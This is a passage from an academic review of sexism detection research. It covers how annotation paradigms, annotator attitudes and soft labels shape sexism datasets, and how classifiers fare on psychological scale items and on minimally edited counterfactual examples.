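Survey researchers usually correct for unequal chances of selection by weighting each case by one divided by its chance. The EDOS posts that Kirk and colleagues drew by toxicity decile come closest to allowing this, but there are only 2,000 of them. If 5% were sexist and 2% of those were backhanded compliments, the estimate of how common such compliments are would depend on two posts. It would also apply only to Gab and 24 subreddits. Weighting can't correct for posts that had no chance of selection, and in a dataset collected only by searching for slurs, that includes every politely worded sexist remark.

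## How annotators turn a definition into labels

Once a team has chosen its texts, annotators read them one at a time and decide which are sexist. Every written definition leaves room for judgement, so the labels also depend on who the annotators are and what the team asks them to do.

### One rule for everyone, or each reader's opinion

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Dataset creators who use the prescriptive approach give all annotators the same detailed rules and ask them to set their own views aside. Those who use the descriptive approach ask each annotator for a personal judgement. A platform that enforces a single content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies how opinions differ needs descriptive ones.

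In one experiment, 60 people labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They were split at random into three groups of 20, which differed only in their instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators who gave their own opinions, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same tweets. So when a paper prints a two-line definition of sexism, its annotators may have used their own definitions instead.

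The two approaches also need different evidence of validity. Prescriptive labels measure sexism as the guidelines define it, so when annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied a rule or the rules have a gap. Kappa is therefore a useful check on how consistently annotators apply the guidelines, but not on whether the guidelines cover every form of sexism.

Descriptive labels measure what annotators believe. A low kappa then shows that annotators are divided, which may be what the researcher wants to know. The main threat to validity is an unrepresentative sample, as in polling. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative spread of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text. They are most critical of datasets whose makers chose neither approach, because the labels don't follow a single rule or work as a survey.

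### The EDOS procedure

Kirk and colleagues chose the prescriptive approach for EDOS. Their guidelines contained definitions, examples and borderline cases. They recruited 19 annotators, all women, who had to pass a test of 200 texts covering all eleven fine-grained forms of sexism. Three annotators labelled each text. If they were not unanimous on whether it was sexist, a team of four experts decided: two of the researchers and two of the most experienced annotators. The experts also chose the category or form when no two annotators agreed on it.

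This procedure is careful, and in pilot tests trained annotators gave much better and more consistent labels than crowd workers. But the entry test selects people who already read texts the way the researchers do, so their agreement is weak evidence that other informed readers would choose the same labels. The four experts also made the final decision whenever annotators disagreed. If readers disagree more about polite sexism than about slurs, the labels for polite sexism depend more on those four people's judgement.

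Kirk and colleagues hired only women as annotators to reduce unconscious bias and to involve the people sexism harms most. This choice probably helps more with hostile sexism than with benevolent sexism, which women in some countries endorse more than men do.

### Crowd workers relabel the same texts

Jiang and colleagues had 43 new annotators relabel 1,600 texts from EDOS and from Guest and colleagues' misogyny dataset. They recruited the annotators, 24 men and 19 women in the United Kingdom, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The annotators received the relevant parts of the original instructions, and each text could get up to 23 labels. The table compares the original labels with the new majority votes.

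| Source | Texts | Originally sexist or misogynistic | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDOS | 1,200 | 299 (25%) | 406 (34%) |
| Guest and colleagues | 400 | 47 (12%) | 97 (24%) |
| Both | 1,600 | 346 (22%) | 503 (31%) |

The crowd labeled 157 more texts as sexist than the trained annotators had, but it also rejected about 45% of the texts that those annotators had called sexist or misogynistic. The old and new labels match on only 70.8% of the texts, so about 467 texts changed label. For the total to rise by 157, about 312 texts must have gained the label and about 155 must have lost it. Measured against the original labels, the crowd's majority vote has a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.55.

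The workers barely agreed with one another either. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Averaging many labels removes some individual error, but not enough here. If any two workers' labels correlate at about 0.02, the average of 23 labels has a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 23 × 0.02/(1 + 22 × 0.02), or 0.32. The rise from 346 to 503 is therefore weak evidence about how much sexism the texts contain.

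Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines produced a kappa of 0.78, but the EDOS rules are detailed too, so detailed rules alone can't ensure agreement. Kirk and colleagues also tested and trained their annotators and stayed in touch with them. Jiang and colleagues wanted to capture a range of perspectives but gave their workers instructions written to impose a single rule, which is close to the mixture that Röttger and colleagues warn against.

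### Whether the workers' attitudes explain their labels

The workers also answered three short questionnaires. One measured right-wing authoritarianism, which combines obedience to authority, attachment to tradition and support for harsh punishment. Another measured social dominance orientation, a preference for some social groups to rank above others. The third measured hostile neosexism, resentment of women's demands.

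Jiang and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how a worker's gender and scores affect the chance of labelling a text sexist. The outcome is a yes-or-no label, so the estimates are presumably in log-odds. The comparison group, women with moderate scores on all three scales, has an estimate of 0.85, which converts to a 70% chance of labelling a typical text sexist (1/(1 + e^(−0.85)) ≈ 0.70). The last column of the table gives the chance for a woman who differs from that group only in the score named.

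| Score | Estimate | Adjusted p-value | Chance of the label "sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High authoritarianism | +2.61 | 0.039 | 97% |
| Very high authoritarianism | +0.73 | 0.82 | 83% |
| High social dominance | −1.71 | 0.039 | 30% |
| High neosexism | −1.54 | 0.039 | 33% |

Workers with low scores on any scale did not differ detectably from those with moderate scores. Men were more likely than women to call a text sexist (+1.16), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.073).

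Jiang and colleagues suggest that neosexist and dominance-oriented workers are lenient because the texts match their own beliefs. This is easy to believe for neosexism, partly because answering the scale's questions requires almost the same judgment as the labeling task. One item is "Many women interpret innocent comments and actions as sexist," and someone who agrees with it will be slow to label a comment sexist.

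Their explanation for authoritarianism is more speculative. Other studies have linked authoritarianism to benevolent sexism, and Jiang and colleagues think this might make authoritarian workers quicker to see sexism, but they didn't measure benevolent sexism. Authoritarian workers might instead object to the swearing and sexual language that fill many of these texts.

The estimated effect falls from 2.61 among workers with high authoritarianism to 0.73 among those with very high authoritarianism, where one would expect it to be at least as large. But both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.7 to 4.5 for the high group and about −1.6 to 3.1 for the very high group. The second interval includes both no effect and an effect as large as the high group's, so there is too little data to show whether the effect grows, levels off or disappears.

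The study has tens of thousands of labels, but attitudes vary only between workers, so the relevant sample size is the 42 workers who remained after Jiang and colleagues dropped one. That is an average of about ten workers for each of the four levels of authoritarianism. Authoritarianism, social dominance and neosexism also tend to occur together. The regression estimates the effect of high authoritarianism in someone with moderate levels of the other two, and the study may have included very few such people.

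The questionnaire data may also be unreliable. Jiang and colleagues report the same average and spread for authoritarianism and neosexism, and the spread they report for social dominance is impossible on a seven-point scale with the average they give. Of the 43 workers, 18 described themselves as bisexual, far more than expected in a British sample, which could mean that some answered carelessly. Jiang and colleagues warn that people on the site may give unreliable personal information.

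An alpha of 0.02 could mean that many workers clicked at random, which would leave little for attitudes to explain. Alpha would also be close to zero if everyone read carefully but some workers called nearly everything sexist and others almost nothing. The regression results point towards the second explanation but don't rule out the first. The neosexism effect is plausible in direction but very uncertain in size, and the authoritarianism effect needs replication before anyone builds on it.

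### Benevolent sexism in the annotators

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, measured benevolent sexism in crowd workers. They gave 109 American workers the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and had them label tweets from a set of 140 that involved seven public figures. Two of the researchers had already labelled the tweets separately, and a legal expert had settled their disagreements. The final labels classed 50 tweets as sexist or misogynistic hate speech.

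Workers with higher benevolent sexism scores tended to agree less with these expert labels (correlation −0.467) and to flag more tweets as abusive (0.477). Since the experts had called most of the tweets harmless, flagging many of them lowered a worker's agreement. Hostile sexism correlated only weakly with agreement (−0.173) and flagging (0.132).

This somewhat supports Jiang and colleagues' guess about authoritarian workers. People who think women need protection would plausibly be quick to condemn attacks on them. Carelessness could also explain this, because people who answer at random get middling questionnaire scores and flag many harmless tweets. But random answers should have produced similar correlations for hostile sexism, and Hettiachchi and colleagues had excluded nine workers who failed attention checks.

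Of the 50 tweets that the experts flagged, 30 were threats, sexualised abuse, objectification or contempt, and 20 were hate speech of other kinds. The scheme had no category for benevolent sexism, so the study can't show whether benevolently sexist annotators recognise it. Barreto and Ellemers found that people tend not to see benevolent views as sexist, which suggests that many of these annotators would miss it. The same annotator could over-report insults while missing sexist compliments.

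More instruction didn't help these workers much. In the first round they chose between "hate speech" and "not hate speech". In the second they had descriptions and examples of five kinds of hate speech. The share of hateful tweets they flagged rose from 50% to 75%, but the share of harmless tweets they flagged also rose, from 28% to 50%, and alpha increased only slightly, from 0.149 to 0.161. Five of the six possible answers in the second round were kinds of hate speech, which may have encouraged them to pick one.

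In interviews with nine other workers, most said they put the instructions ahead of their own views because they feared losing their pay. One had learned from earlier jobs that real hate speech should involve a call to violence or something close to it, so a definition from one project can affect labels in the next. Another admitted that on some days they felt "I hate how sensitive the whole world is today" and chose "not hate speech" as a result. All nine said that the tweets were hard to judge with so little context.

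### The annotator as part of the instrument

The effect of annotators' attitudes on labels is a special problem for measuring sexism because one of those attitudes, neosexism, is itself a form of sexism. If neosexism makes people less willing to call texts sexist, the instrument becomes less sensitive where sexism is more common.

If researchers label a sample of posts every five years, with new annotators each time, and neosexism spreads among both users and annotators, the measured rate of sexism could stay level or even fall while the posts get worse, because the annotators also become more tolerant. The effect could be large, according to Jiang and colleagues' rough estimates. Women with moderate scores would each have a 70% chance of labeling a typical text sexist, so a panel of them would usually vote it sexist. If the panel differed only in having high neosexism, each member's chance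 would be 33%, and the panel would usually vote the text not sexist.

In the earlier formula, label = sexism + b + ε, an attitude that varies among annotators adds to the individual error ε. An attitude that most of them share adds to b, and using more annotators doesn't reduce b. Researchers can't correct for b by assuming that sexist annotators always flag too little, because authoritarian and benevolently sexist workers flagged more than others.

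Demographic quotas are only a partial remedy. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant effect of gender or age on whether annotators called tweets sexist, and the content of the tweet mattered more than all the demographic variables together. But Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of white annotators of labelling a tweet sexist, while annotators from Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those from the comparison region. For a Black annotator from Africa, these effects are in opposite directions, so it would be unwise to treat either as a fixed trait of a group.

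Annotators who understand the guidelines can still differ in how readily they call a comment sexist. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers label each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. Their guidelines explicitly covered benevolent sexism and the denial of discrimination. To catch careless work, they hid clear-cut comments among the others, and every annotator labelled at least 95% of these correctly. Yet one of the three Moroccan annotators labelled 33% of the comments sexist, while another labelled 55% of the same comments sexist. Annotators disagreed on about a third of all the comments. The results on the clear-cut comments make carelessness an unlikely explanation for such gaps, but they can't show whose threshold is right.

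### Keeping every label

Researchers known as perspectivists think it is a mistake to reduce these differences to one answer. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) defines strong perspectivism as collecting several labels for each text and keeping them all through training and testing. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) point out that "bias" can mean either statistical deviation or prejudice, and that the two are easy to confuse. An annotator who often departs from the average is biased in the statistical sense. A majority vote discards her label even if she belongs to the group under attack and understands a remark that the others don't, in which case the average may be the prejudiced judgement.

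EXIST puts this approach into practice. Six people label each tweet, and the organisers publish the individual labels. Competitors can train on soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. If four of six call a tweet sexist, its hard label is 1 and its soft label, s, is 0.67. Training then minimises the loss

−s × log(p) − (1 − s) × log(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability that the tweet is sexist. For a single tweet this is smallest when p equals s, so the model learns to predict how divided the annotators were. In the soft track of the 2026 edition, as *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* describes it, the target is the observed distribution of the annotators' answers.

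Six annotators can split three to three, which leaves no majority to determine a hard label. *Au-delà du Texte* (Nowakowski, Egyed-Zsigmond and colleagues) reports such ties for 12.4% of the 2025 training tweets. Another 39.0% had a majority for "sexist", so the share of sexist tweets is 39% if ties count as "not sexist" and 51% if they count as "sexist". Fritzsche, Felser and Spranger (2025) write in *COMFOR at EXIST 2025* that they counted ties as sexist, but their published totals for the same tweets fit only the opposite rule.

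The choice of target also affects which system ranks highest. Bazaid and Zubiaga note that the team that won under hard labels in 2023 came only 14th to 16th under soft ones. In their experiments with Arabic language models, soft labels barely changed the average macro-F1 (0.774, against 0.765 with hard labels). They moved predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models couldn't reliably identify which comments people would disagree about.

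A soft label from six people is a rough estimate of wider opinion. If exactly half of some population would call a tweet sexist, six people drawn from it at random will split three to three only 31% of the time. The label also depends heavily on who the six people are. In the English EXIST data, *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) found that individual annotators called between 10.5% and 93.0% of their tweets sexist. Each group of six labelled its own separate set of about 57 tweets. Chance differences between these sets would explain gaps of several percentage points, but not a range that wide.

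### A distribution of opinions is not an amount of sexism

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, object that perspectivism treats every position on sexism as equally valid. They separate offence, which is a personal experience, from sexism, which depends on stereotypes that a culture shares. Two readers can be offended to different degrees by a remark that women need protecting, and both can be right about their own reactions. But on the paper's account, whether the remark expresses a stereotype about women doesn't vary from reader to reader.

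Suppose two of six annotators call "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" sexist, giving it a soft label of 0.33. A model that outputs 0.33 has predicted the vote perfectly, but that number doesn't measure how sexist the sentence is. Another text might get the same label because annotators couldn't tell whether it was a joke, or because they all found it borderline. If more people came to believe that women are delicate, the soft label for the same sentence would probably fall. The drop would accurately reflect opinion, but the sentence would be just as sexist by Glick and Fiske's definition, since their theory predicts that people will overlook benevolent sexism.

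Their objection seems right for anyone who wants to measure sexism, but it leaves open who decides what counts as a stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend annotators with relevant experience of discrimination, and separate labels for sexism and offence, but concede that it may be impossible to recruit people who can recognise every case. The activists who labelled the Uli dataset had encountered or responded to abuse, yet Arora and colleagues found that they still disagreed, partly because they imagined different people receiving a post. The project therefore split its question about gendered abuse in two.

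The objection also applies to majority votes, because a majority is only a distribution of opinions with the minority removed. Fleisig and colleagues accept that researchers must sometimes limit acceptable disagreement, but ask them to state those limits openly. They also observe that most perspectivist papers still test their models against majority labels.

The two positions can be combined. A team can write prescriptive guidelines that cover every form of sexism it wants to measure, train its annotators to apply them, and still publish each person's labels. If it also measures the annotators' own sexism, other researchers can check whether the result depends on who did the labelling. That check requires all the annotators to label some of the same texts. Otherwise, as with EXIST's separate groups, researchers can't fully tell whether a group labelled more tweets as sexist because it was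 stricter or because its tweets were more sexist.

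## Classifiers tested on items from psychological scales

Scoring a classifier against the labels of even well-trained annotators measures its agreement with people who read the same kind of text. Sentences from psychologists' questionnaires are linked to sexism in a different way, through research on how large numbers of people respond to them. A classifier that measures sexism as psychologists understand it should recognise "Men are better leaders than women" as sexist even if its training data contains no similar tweet.

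Samory and colleagues ran the most direct early test of classifiers on items from psychological scales, using logistic regression, a small neural network and BERT. All three models date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. The test's design is still useful because it shows how a classifier can score well without recognising sexism.

### From questionnaires to a codebook

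The researchers gathered 941 items from 29 questionnaires published between 1936 and 2015. Seven of the questionnaires, including the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory and the modern sexism and neosexism scales, measure sexism or something very close to it. The other 22 cover related attitudes, such as views of feminism, family roles and how men should behave.

They dropped 105 items that named a country, depended on Western customs, applied to readers of only one sex or were overly sexual, and another 72 that were near-duplicates. That left 764 items. Agreement indicates sexism for 536 of them, and the other 228 are reverse-scored. The rule against naming countries would exclude the typical modern sexism item, which says that discrimination is no longer a problem "in the United States". Modern sexism may therefore be less well represented in the final set than in the original scales.

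One of the researchers, who had a background in social psychology, sorted the sexist items from the seven main scales into four categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | How women and men ought to behave | Women "should be careful not to appear smarter" than the men they date |
| Stereotypes and comparisons | How women and men supposedly are | "Men are better leaders than women" |
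| Endorsing inequality | Admitting that inequality exists and defending it | Employers should prefer men for many jobs |
| Denying inequality and rejecting feminism | Claiming that women already have equality, or opposing feminism | A tweet about the "poison of victimhood known as feminism" |

The codebook doesn't have separate categories for hostile and benevolent sexism. The belief that women are purer than men and the belief that they can't drive are both classified as stereotypes. The codebook can therefore cover benevolent sexism, but its labels don't show how much of it a dataset contains or how much a classifier misses.

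When crowd workers tried out the categories on 91 items, they nearly always agreed with the researchers about expectations and stereotypes. They agreed on only three of the seven items that endorse inequality and eight of the 15 that deny it. They often classed denials of inequality, the category closest to modern sexism, as stereotypes, so counts of denials are less reliable than the overall count of sexist texts.

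Questionnaire items state beliefs in civil language. A codebook based only on them would miss an insult such as "who asked you? Stupid bitch", which expresses no belief about women. The researchers therefore added a separate label for phrasing, which could be civil, uncivil but not sexist, or uncivil and sexist. A text counts as sexist if either its content or its phrasing is sexist.

Five crowd workers who had passed a test on the researchers' definition then judged each of the 764 items, which included both sexist and reverse-scored items. Their majority verdict matched the scales' own scoring for 743 items (97.25%). The 21 mismatches were mostly items expressing sexism against men or benevolent sexism towards women, which Barreto and Ellemers found people tend to overlook.

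### Relabelling the older tweets

The same kind of workers applied the codebook to tweets from older datasets and to the new "call me sexist, but" collection.

| Texts | Number labelled | Judged sexist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled sexist | 678 | 278 | 41% |
| Tweets that Jha and Mamidi had labelled benevolent | 678 | 183 | 27% |
| Tweets that Waseem and Hovy had labelled neither sexist nor racist | 678 | 8 | 1% |
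| "Call me sexist, but" tweets | 1,280 | 773 | 60% |
| Scale items | 764 | 536 | 70% |

The benevolent tweets were all those available, while the other two older groups were samples. In all three sets of supposedly sexist tweets, most of the sexist content was stereotypes and comparisons, followed by behavioural expectations.

Rudeness explains some of the rejected labels. The workers judged about half of the uncivil tweets in Waseem and Hovy's sexist class to be not sexist. One tweet expressed the hope that Kat, the cooking-show contestant, would be hit by a bus. That is abusive, but it doesn't mention her sex or express any belief about women.

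The low figure for benevolent tweets is harder to interpret. Samory and colleagues conclude that most of them had been mislabelled, which is plausible for a set collected by searching for phrases such as "like a man". But the workers' form may also have excluded some genuine benevolent sexism, because its option for non-sexist content was "not a direct statement of sexist opinion". Jha and Mamidi's example "It's so good that I thought your brother wrote it!" implies something about women's ability without stating it, so a worker who followed the form closely could label it non-sexist. The relabelling probably removed many harmless tweets along with some indirect sexism, and the published counts don't show how many of each.

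### Minimally edited examples

The researchers also asked workers to make sexist texts non-sexist with as few changes as possible, while ensuring the texts still made sense. In "women are usually not as smart as men", for example, a worker could delete "not" or replace "smart" with "tall". Workers produced about 2,200 such edits. Other workers then labelled the results, and the researchers discarded the 2.3% that still seemed sexist.

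A text and its edited version have nearly the same topic, style and length. In the earlier formula D = G(C, Z), the edit changes C, the sexism, but leaves most of Z unchanged, so a model that relied on Z can no longer distinguish the two texts.

For the harder test, the researchers replaced every non-sexist text in the test set with an edited one. The logistic regression trained on the older tweets with the new labels scored about 90% macro-F1 on the ordinary test but below 70% on the harder one.

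The sexist half of the test set was the same in both cases, so the drop came from false alarms. Suppose a classifier tested on 100 sexist and 100 non-sexist texts catches 90 of the sexist ones and wrongly flags 10 of the others, for a macro-F1 of 0.90. If it catches the same 90 but wrongly flags 50 of the edited texts, its macro-F1 is 0.69. A fall to just under 70% is therefore what one would expect from a classifier that wrongly flags half of the edited texts.

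The researchers then replaced half of the non-sexist training texts with an equal number of edited ones. Models trained this way did as well or better on the harder test. They also did slightly better on the ordinary test, though the difference was within the margin of error.

### What the models used instead

A simple rule that flags any text containing a gendered word reached a macro-F1 of 73% on the older tweets with their original labels. A model's score on those tweets must be well above 73% to suggest that the model detects more than the topic.

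Perspective's toxicity score did worse than the rule on every set of tweets, even though the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the training texts. In the benevolent set, sexist tweets had higher toxicity scores than non-sexist ones, but lower scores than the non-sexist tweets in the hostile set, many of which were plain abuse. So no single cut-off could separate sexist from non-sexist tweets in both sets.

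After the relabelling, "kat" had a weight of −1.07 in the logistic regression, making it the third strongest sign that a tweet was not sexist. The workers had labelled many attacks on Kat abusive but not sexist, and the model learned to associate her name with that label. Her name would have slightly lowered the sexism score of a tweet telling Kat to get back in the kitchen because she is a woman.

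Under the 2016 labels, the name was probably a sign of a sexist tweet instead, since "kat" was among the most frequent terms in the tweets that Waseem and Hovy called sexist. Better labels changed what the model associated with the name, but the model still used a contestant's name as evidence. In the model trained with edited texts, "kat" was no longer among the five strongest signs of a non-sexist tweet. The top three were "people", "kid" and "person".

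### Scores on the scale items

None of the models did well on the questionnaire items.

| Training texts | Model | Macro-F1 on scale items |
|---|---|---|
| Older tweets with their original labels | Logistic regression | 42% |
| Mixture of all the sources | BERT | 60% |
| The same mixture with edited texts | BERT | 63% |
| Scale items | Best of the three kinds of model | 72% |

The researchers say they balanced the two classes, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a program that gave every item the same label would score 33%. The model that scored 42% had learned almost nothing from the older tweets that carried over to the questionnaires.

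Samory and colleagues say the model that scored 63% was trained on texts from outside the scales, but they also say its training data combined all their datasets, which include the scale items. If the training data did include those items, 63% overstates how well a model trained only on tweets would do.

Academics write questionnaire items in neutral language, which partly explains why models trained on tweets struggle with them. Style can't explain why models trained on other scale items still reached only 72%. The researchers take this as a sign that the items are inherently hard, but there are at least two other possible reasons. One is the small training set. Balancing the classes left only 228 items of each kind, and training used 70% of the total, or about 320 items.

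The other is that sexist and reverse-scored items are about the same subjects. One scale has an item saying that a modern girl is entitled to the same freedom as a modern boy, which shares most of its vocabulary with items that deny her that freedom. Topic words are therefore little help in telling the items apart, as in a set of edited examples. The 72% is best compared with the score of under 70% on edited tweets, not the 90% on ordinary ones.

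The overall score is also a poor measure of how well a model detects benevolent sexism. At most 11 of the 764 items are benevolent sexism items from the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. Other scales contain similar statements, but a model could miss all 11 with little effect on its macro-F1.

On the whole mixture, BERT made more errors on sexist tweets from the benevolent set, on texts that endorsed inequality, and on texts that human annotators disagreed on. Training with edited texts helped it distinguish sexist from non-sexist insults.

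### The objection that attitudes are not utterances

There is a serious objection to using scale items to test classifiers at all. A psychologist who prints "Women seek power by getting control over men" on a questionnaire isn't asserting it. The measurement comes from people's answers to the item, so the score describes the respondent.

A classifier receives the questionnaire item without anyone's answer to it. When the same sentence appears on a social network, somebody wrote it for a reason, often to or about a particular person. A woman may quote it to complain about her boss, or a comedian may post it to mock the people who believe it, and readers would reasonably judge these posts differently even though the words are the same. A questionnaire item has no speaker, target or purpose of this kind.

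Whether an utterance is sexist can therefore differ from whether the attitude it states is sexist. Insults such as "basic bitch" can be sexist without expressing any belief that a scale measures. The inventory's reverse-scored item "In a disaster, women need not be rescued first" counts as non-sexist, but the same sentence could be contemptuous if posted under a report of women drowning in a ferry accident. Someone who accepts this argument can say that a classifier that scores low on scale items has only failed at a task it wasn't built for.

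Samory and colleagues concede much of this. They added the phrasing categories because scales measure attitudes rather than behaviour. They also acknowledge that tweets may be sarcastic, quoted or joking, and cite research showing that people's judgements of a remark depend on the sex of the speaker and the recipient, their relationship, and what the speaker seems to intend. They reply that some statements would strike almost everyone as sexist even without context, and cite the 97.25% agreement as evidence.

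The workers judged the items as bare sentences, without knowing how any respondent had answered. The classifiers had the same information, so the absence of a speaker can't explain why they did so much worse. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is simple agreement and the other is macro-F1 on balanced classes. But the gap is large, and it is good evidence that the models couldn't recognise many plainly stated sexist beliefs.

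The reply doesn't extend to tweets, because a few words about the speaker's attitude can change how people judge the rest of a tweet. In the researchers' pilot study, annotators were more likely to call a tweet sexist when it still began with "call me sexist, but", so the team removed the phrase before the main labelling. The 97.25% figure is also partly circular, since the workers had learned a codebook derived from seven of the same scales.

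A low score on the scale items counts against the claim that a classifier measures sexist beliefs. A high score would support that claim but wouldn't show that the classifier can correctly classify quotations, jokes or insults.

GESIS's *The “Call Me Sexist But” Dataset* (2021), a blog post about the project, goes further and proposes holding a perfect model to the same standard as a person answering a sexism scale. This confuses answering a scale with recognising sexism. Respondents report whether they agree with each item, which even a deeply sexist person can do well. A classifier should be compared with the crowd workers, who had to recognise which items were sexist.

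In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) set out to ask language models, in German, whether they agreed with sexist statements. They took half of the statements from the tweets that Samory's team had labelled, but first had to turn each tweet into an item by rewriting it by hand as a concrete statement of its core message. That step removes the joke, the target and the occasion, which a classifier needs to consider, according to the objection.

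Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, had 17 models answer the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women and counted the gender-stereotyped words. Models with higher sexism scores did not write more biased letters, and the correlation was, if anything, negative. Reversing the order of the answer options also changed the models' answers. A model's agreement with scale items is therefore a poor guide to what it writes. The study didn't test whether the models could detect sexism in other people's texts.

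### What training on edited examples improves

Several members of the original team later studied why edited examples help. In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) mainly tested whether a model trained on their own labelled texts could also label English tweets from EXIST. BERT's macro-F1 on these tweets was 0.56 when trained without edits and 0.66 when edited texts replaced a quarter of its training texts. With the edits, its score on unedited texts from its own dataset fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

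The edits may have stopped the model from using clues peculiar to one dataset, which would explain the small loss on familiar texts and the larger gain on new ones. The logistic regression's weights partly support this explanation. The weight of "football" as a sign of sexism fell from 2.98 to 1.25, and "kat" and "andre" dropped out of the twenty strongest signs that a text was not sexist.

But with edits, other clues replaced them. Those twenty words now included "adults", "kids", "rookie", "grownups" and "elders", which workers had almost certainly put in place of "women" or "girls". Samory's team had limited edited texts to half of the non-sexist class so that models wouldn't learn the editors' habits, but this seems to have worked only in part.

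The weight of "women" as a sign of sexism also rose, from 3.67 to 6.08. In a tweet where the word has a frequency value of 0.3, it then multiplies the odds of the label "sexist" by about 6.2 instead of 3.0. Sen and colleagues regard this as an improvement because they treat gendered words as core features of sexism. That is questionable, since most sentences about women aren't sexist.

The way the workers edited the texts explains the change. About 79% of the edits for sexism added or removed a gendered word, as when "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". The workers only turned sexist texts into non-sexist ones, so in many training pairs the sexist text mentioned women and the non-sexist version didn't. This teaches a model to treat mentions of women as a sign of sexism. An edit such as "women are usually as smart as men" is better training data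 because it keeps the gendered words and changes the claim.

### The errors that edited examples add

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) examined whether such training causes false alarms. They tested BERT on EXIST tweets containing gendered words and on the sentences about women in HateCheck, a collection of short texts written to test for weaknesses in hate speech detectors. In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of non-sexist texts that the model flagged, and the miss rate is the share of sexist texts that it did not flag.

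| Test texts | Edited texts in training | False alarms | Misses | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXIST tweets with gendered words | No | 16% | 64% | 0.57 |
| EXIST tweets with gendered words | Yes | 37% | 33% | 0.65 |
| HateCheck sentences about women | No | 32% | 57% | 0.49 |
| HateCheck sentences about women | Yes | 49% | 41% | 0.53 |

Among the EXIST tweets, 1,178 were sexist and 1,046 were not. Training with edits therefore caught about 365 more sexist tweets and wrongly flagged about 220 more non-sexist ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on how the classifier is used. It would be much worse in an ordinary stream of posts, where non-sexist mentions of women far outnumber sexist ones.

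Macro-F1 rose in both tests, but a model can raise it here just by flagging more texts. A fairer comparison averages the share of sexist texts flagged and the share of harmless texts not flagged. On EXIST, this average rose from 0.60 to 0.65, so the edits made the model somewhat better at distinguishing sexist texts from harmless ones. On HateCheck, it stayed at about 0.55. The model flagged more of the HateCheck sentences as sexist but got no better at identifying which ones were.

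These false alarms can affect the people a classifier is supposed to help. Sen and colleagues point out that women who describe their experience of sexism use the same gendered words as those who attack them. EXIST labels many such reports as sexist, so the false-alarm rate on its tweets doesn't fully capture this problem.

In the 2021 study, edits to gendered words improved results on new tweets more than other edits, such as adding "not". But in the 2022 study, models trained on those same gendered-word edits had the highest false-alarm rate on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing the kinds of edit reduced false alarms without lowering macro-F1. The results for sexism were less clear, partly because the team had few edits that left the gendered words unchanged.

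Writing edits by hand is slow, so Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, had three programs write them. They checked 100 edits from each program and found that 57% of the 300 were still sexist. One program changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "Men are less willing to take risks than women", replacing one stereotype with another. ChatGPT failed in only 14% of cases, but it changed nearly 12 words per text on average, while human editors changed between two and three. Mixing human and machine edits gave the best results on new sexism datasets. These programs are from 2023 or earlier, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

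### Tests of newer models

In the same study, ChatGPT also labeled texts directly after being shown a few examples. It often beat the specially trained models on the older sexism datasets but did poorly on EDOS, which came out after ChatGPT's launch. Sen and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had already seen the older datasets, possibly with their labels, during training.

Reuver, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism*, tested GPT-4o on 500 texts from Samory's dataset, giving it various definitions of sexism. Its average macro-F1 was between 0.81 and 0.83, depending on who had written the definition. GPT-4o had no special training for the task, so this is a considerable advance on the models of 2021.

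That score combines tweets with scale items, so it isn't comparable to the earlier 63% or 72%. Scale items make up about a fifth of the dataset's labelled texts, excluding the edited ones. If the sample had the same proportion, GPT-4o could have labelled 90% of the tweets but only half of the scale items correctly and still scored 82% overall. It may well have done much better on the scale items, but its accuracy on them can't be worked out from the combined score.

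Prior exposure is also an especially serious problem with scale items. The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory was published in 1996, and many web pages reproduce its items under headings that identify them as measures of sexism. A language model could recognise "Many women have a quality of purity that few men possess" as a questionnaire item but miss the same belief in a birthday message. To deal with this problem, Jung and colleagues had GPT-5 reword every item and two researchers correct the results. The reworded items could also be used to test whether classifiers detect sexism, with separate scores for the hostile and benevolent items.

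## What classifiers miss, and what they mistake for sexism

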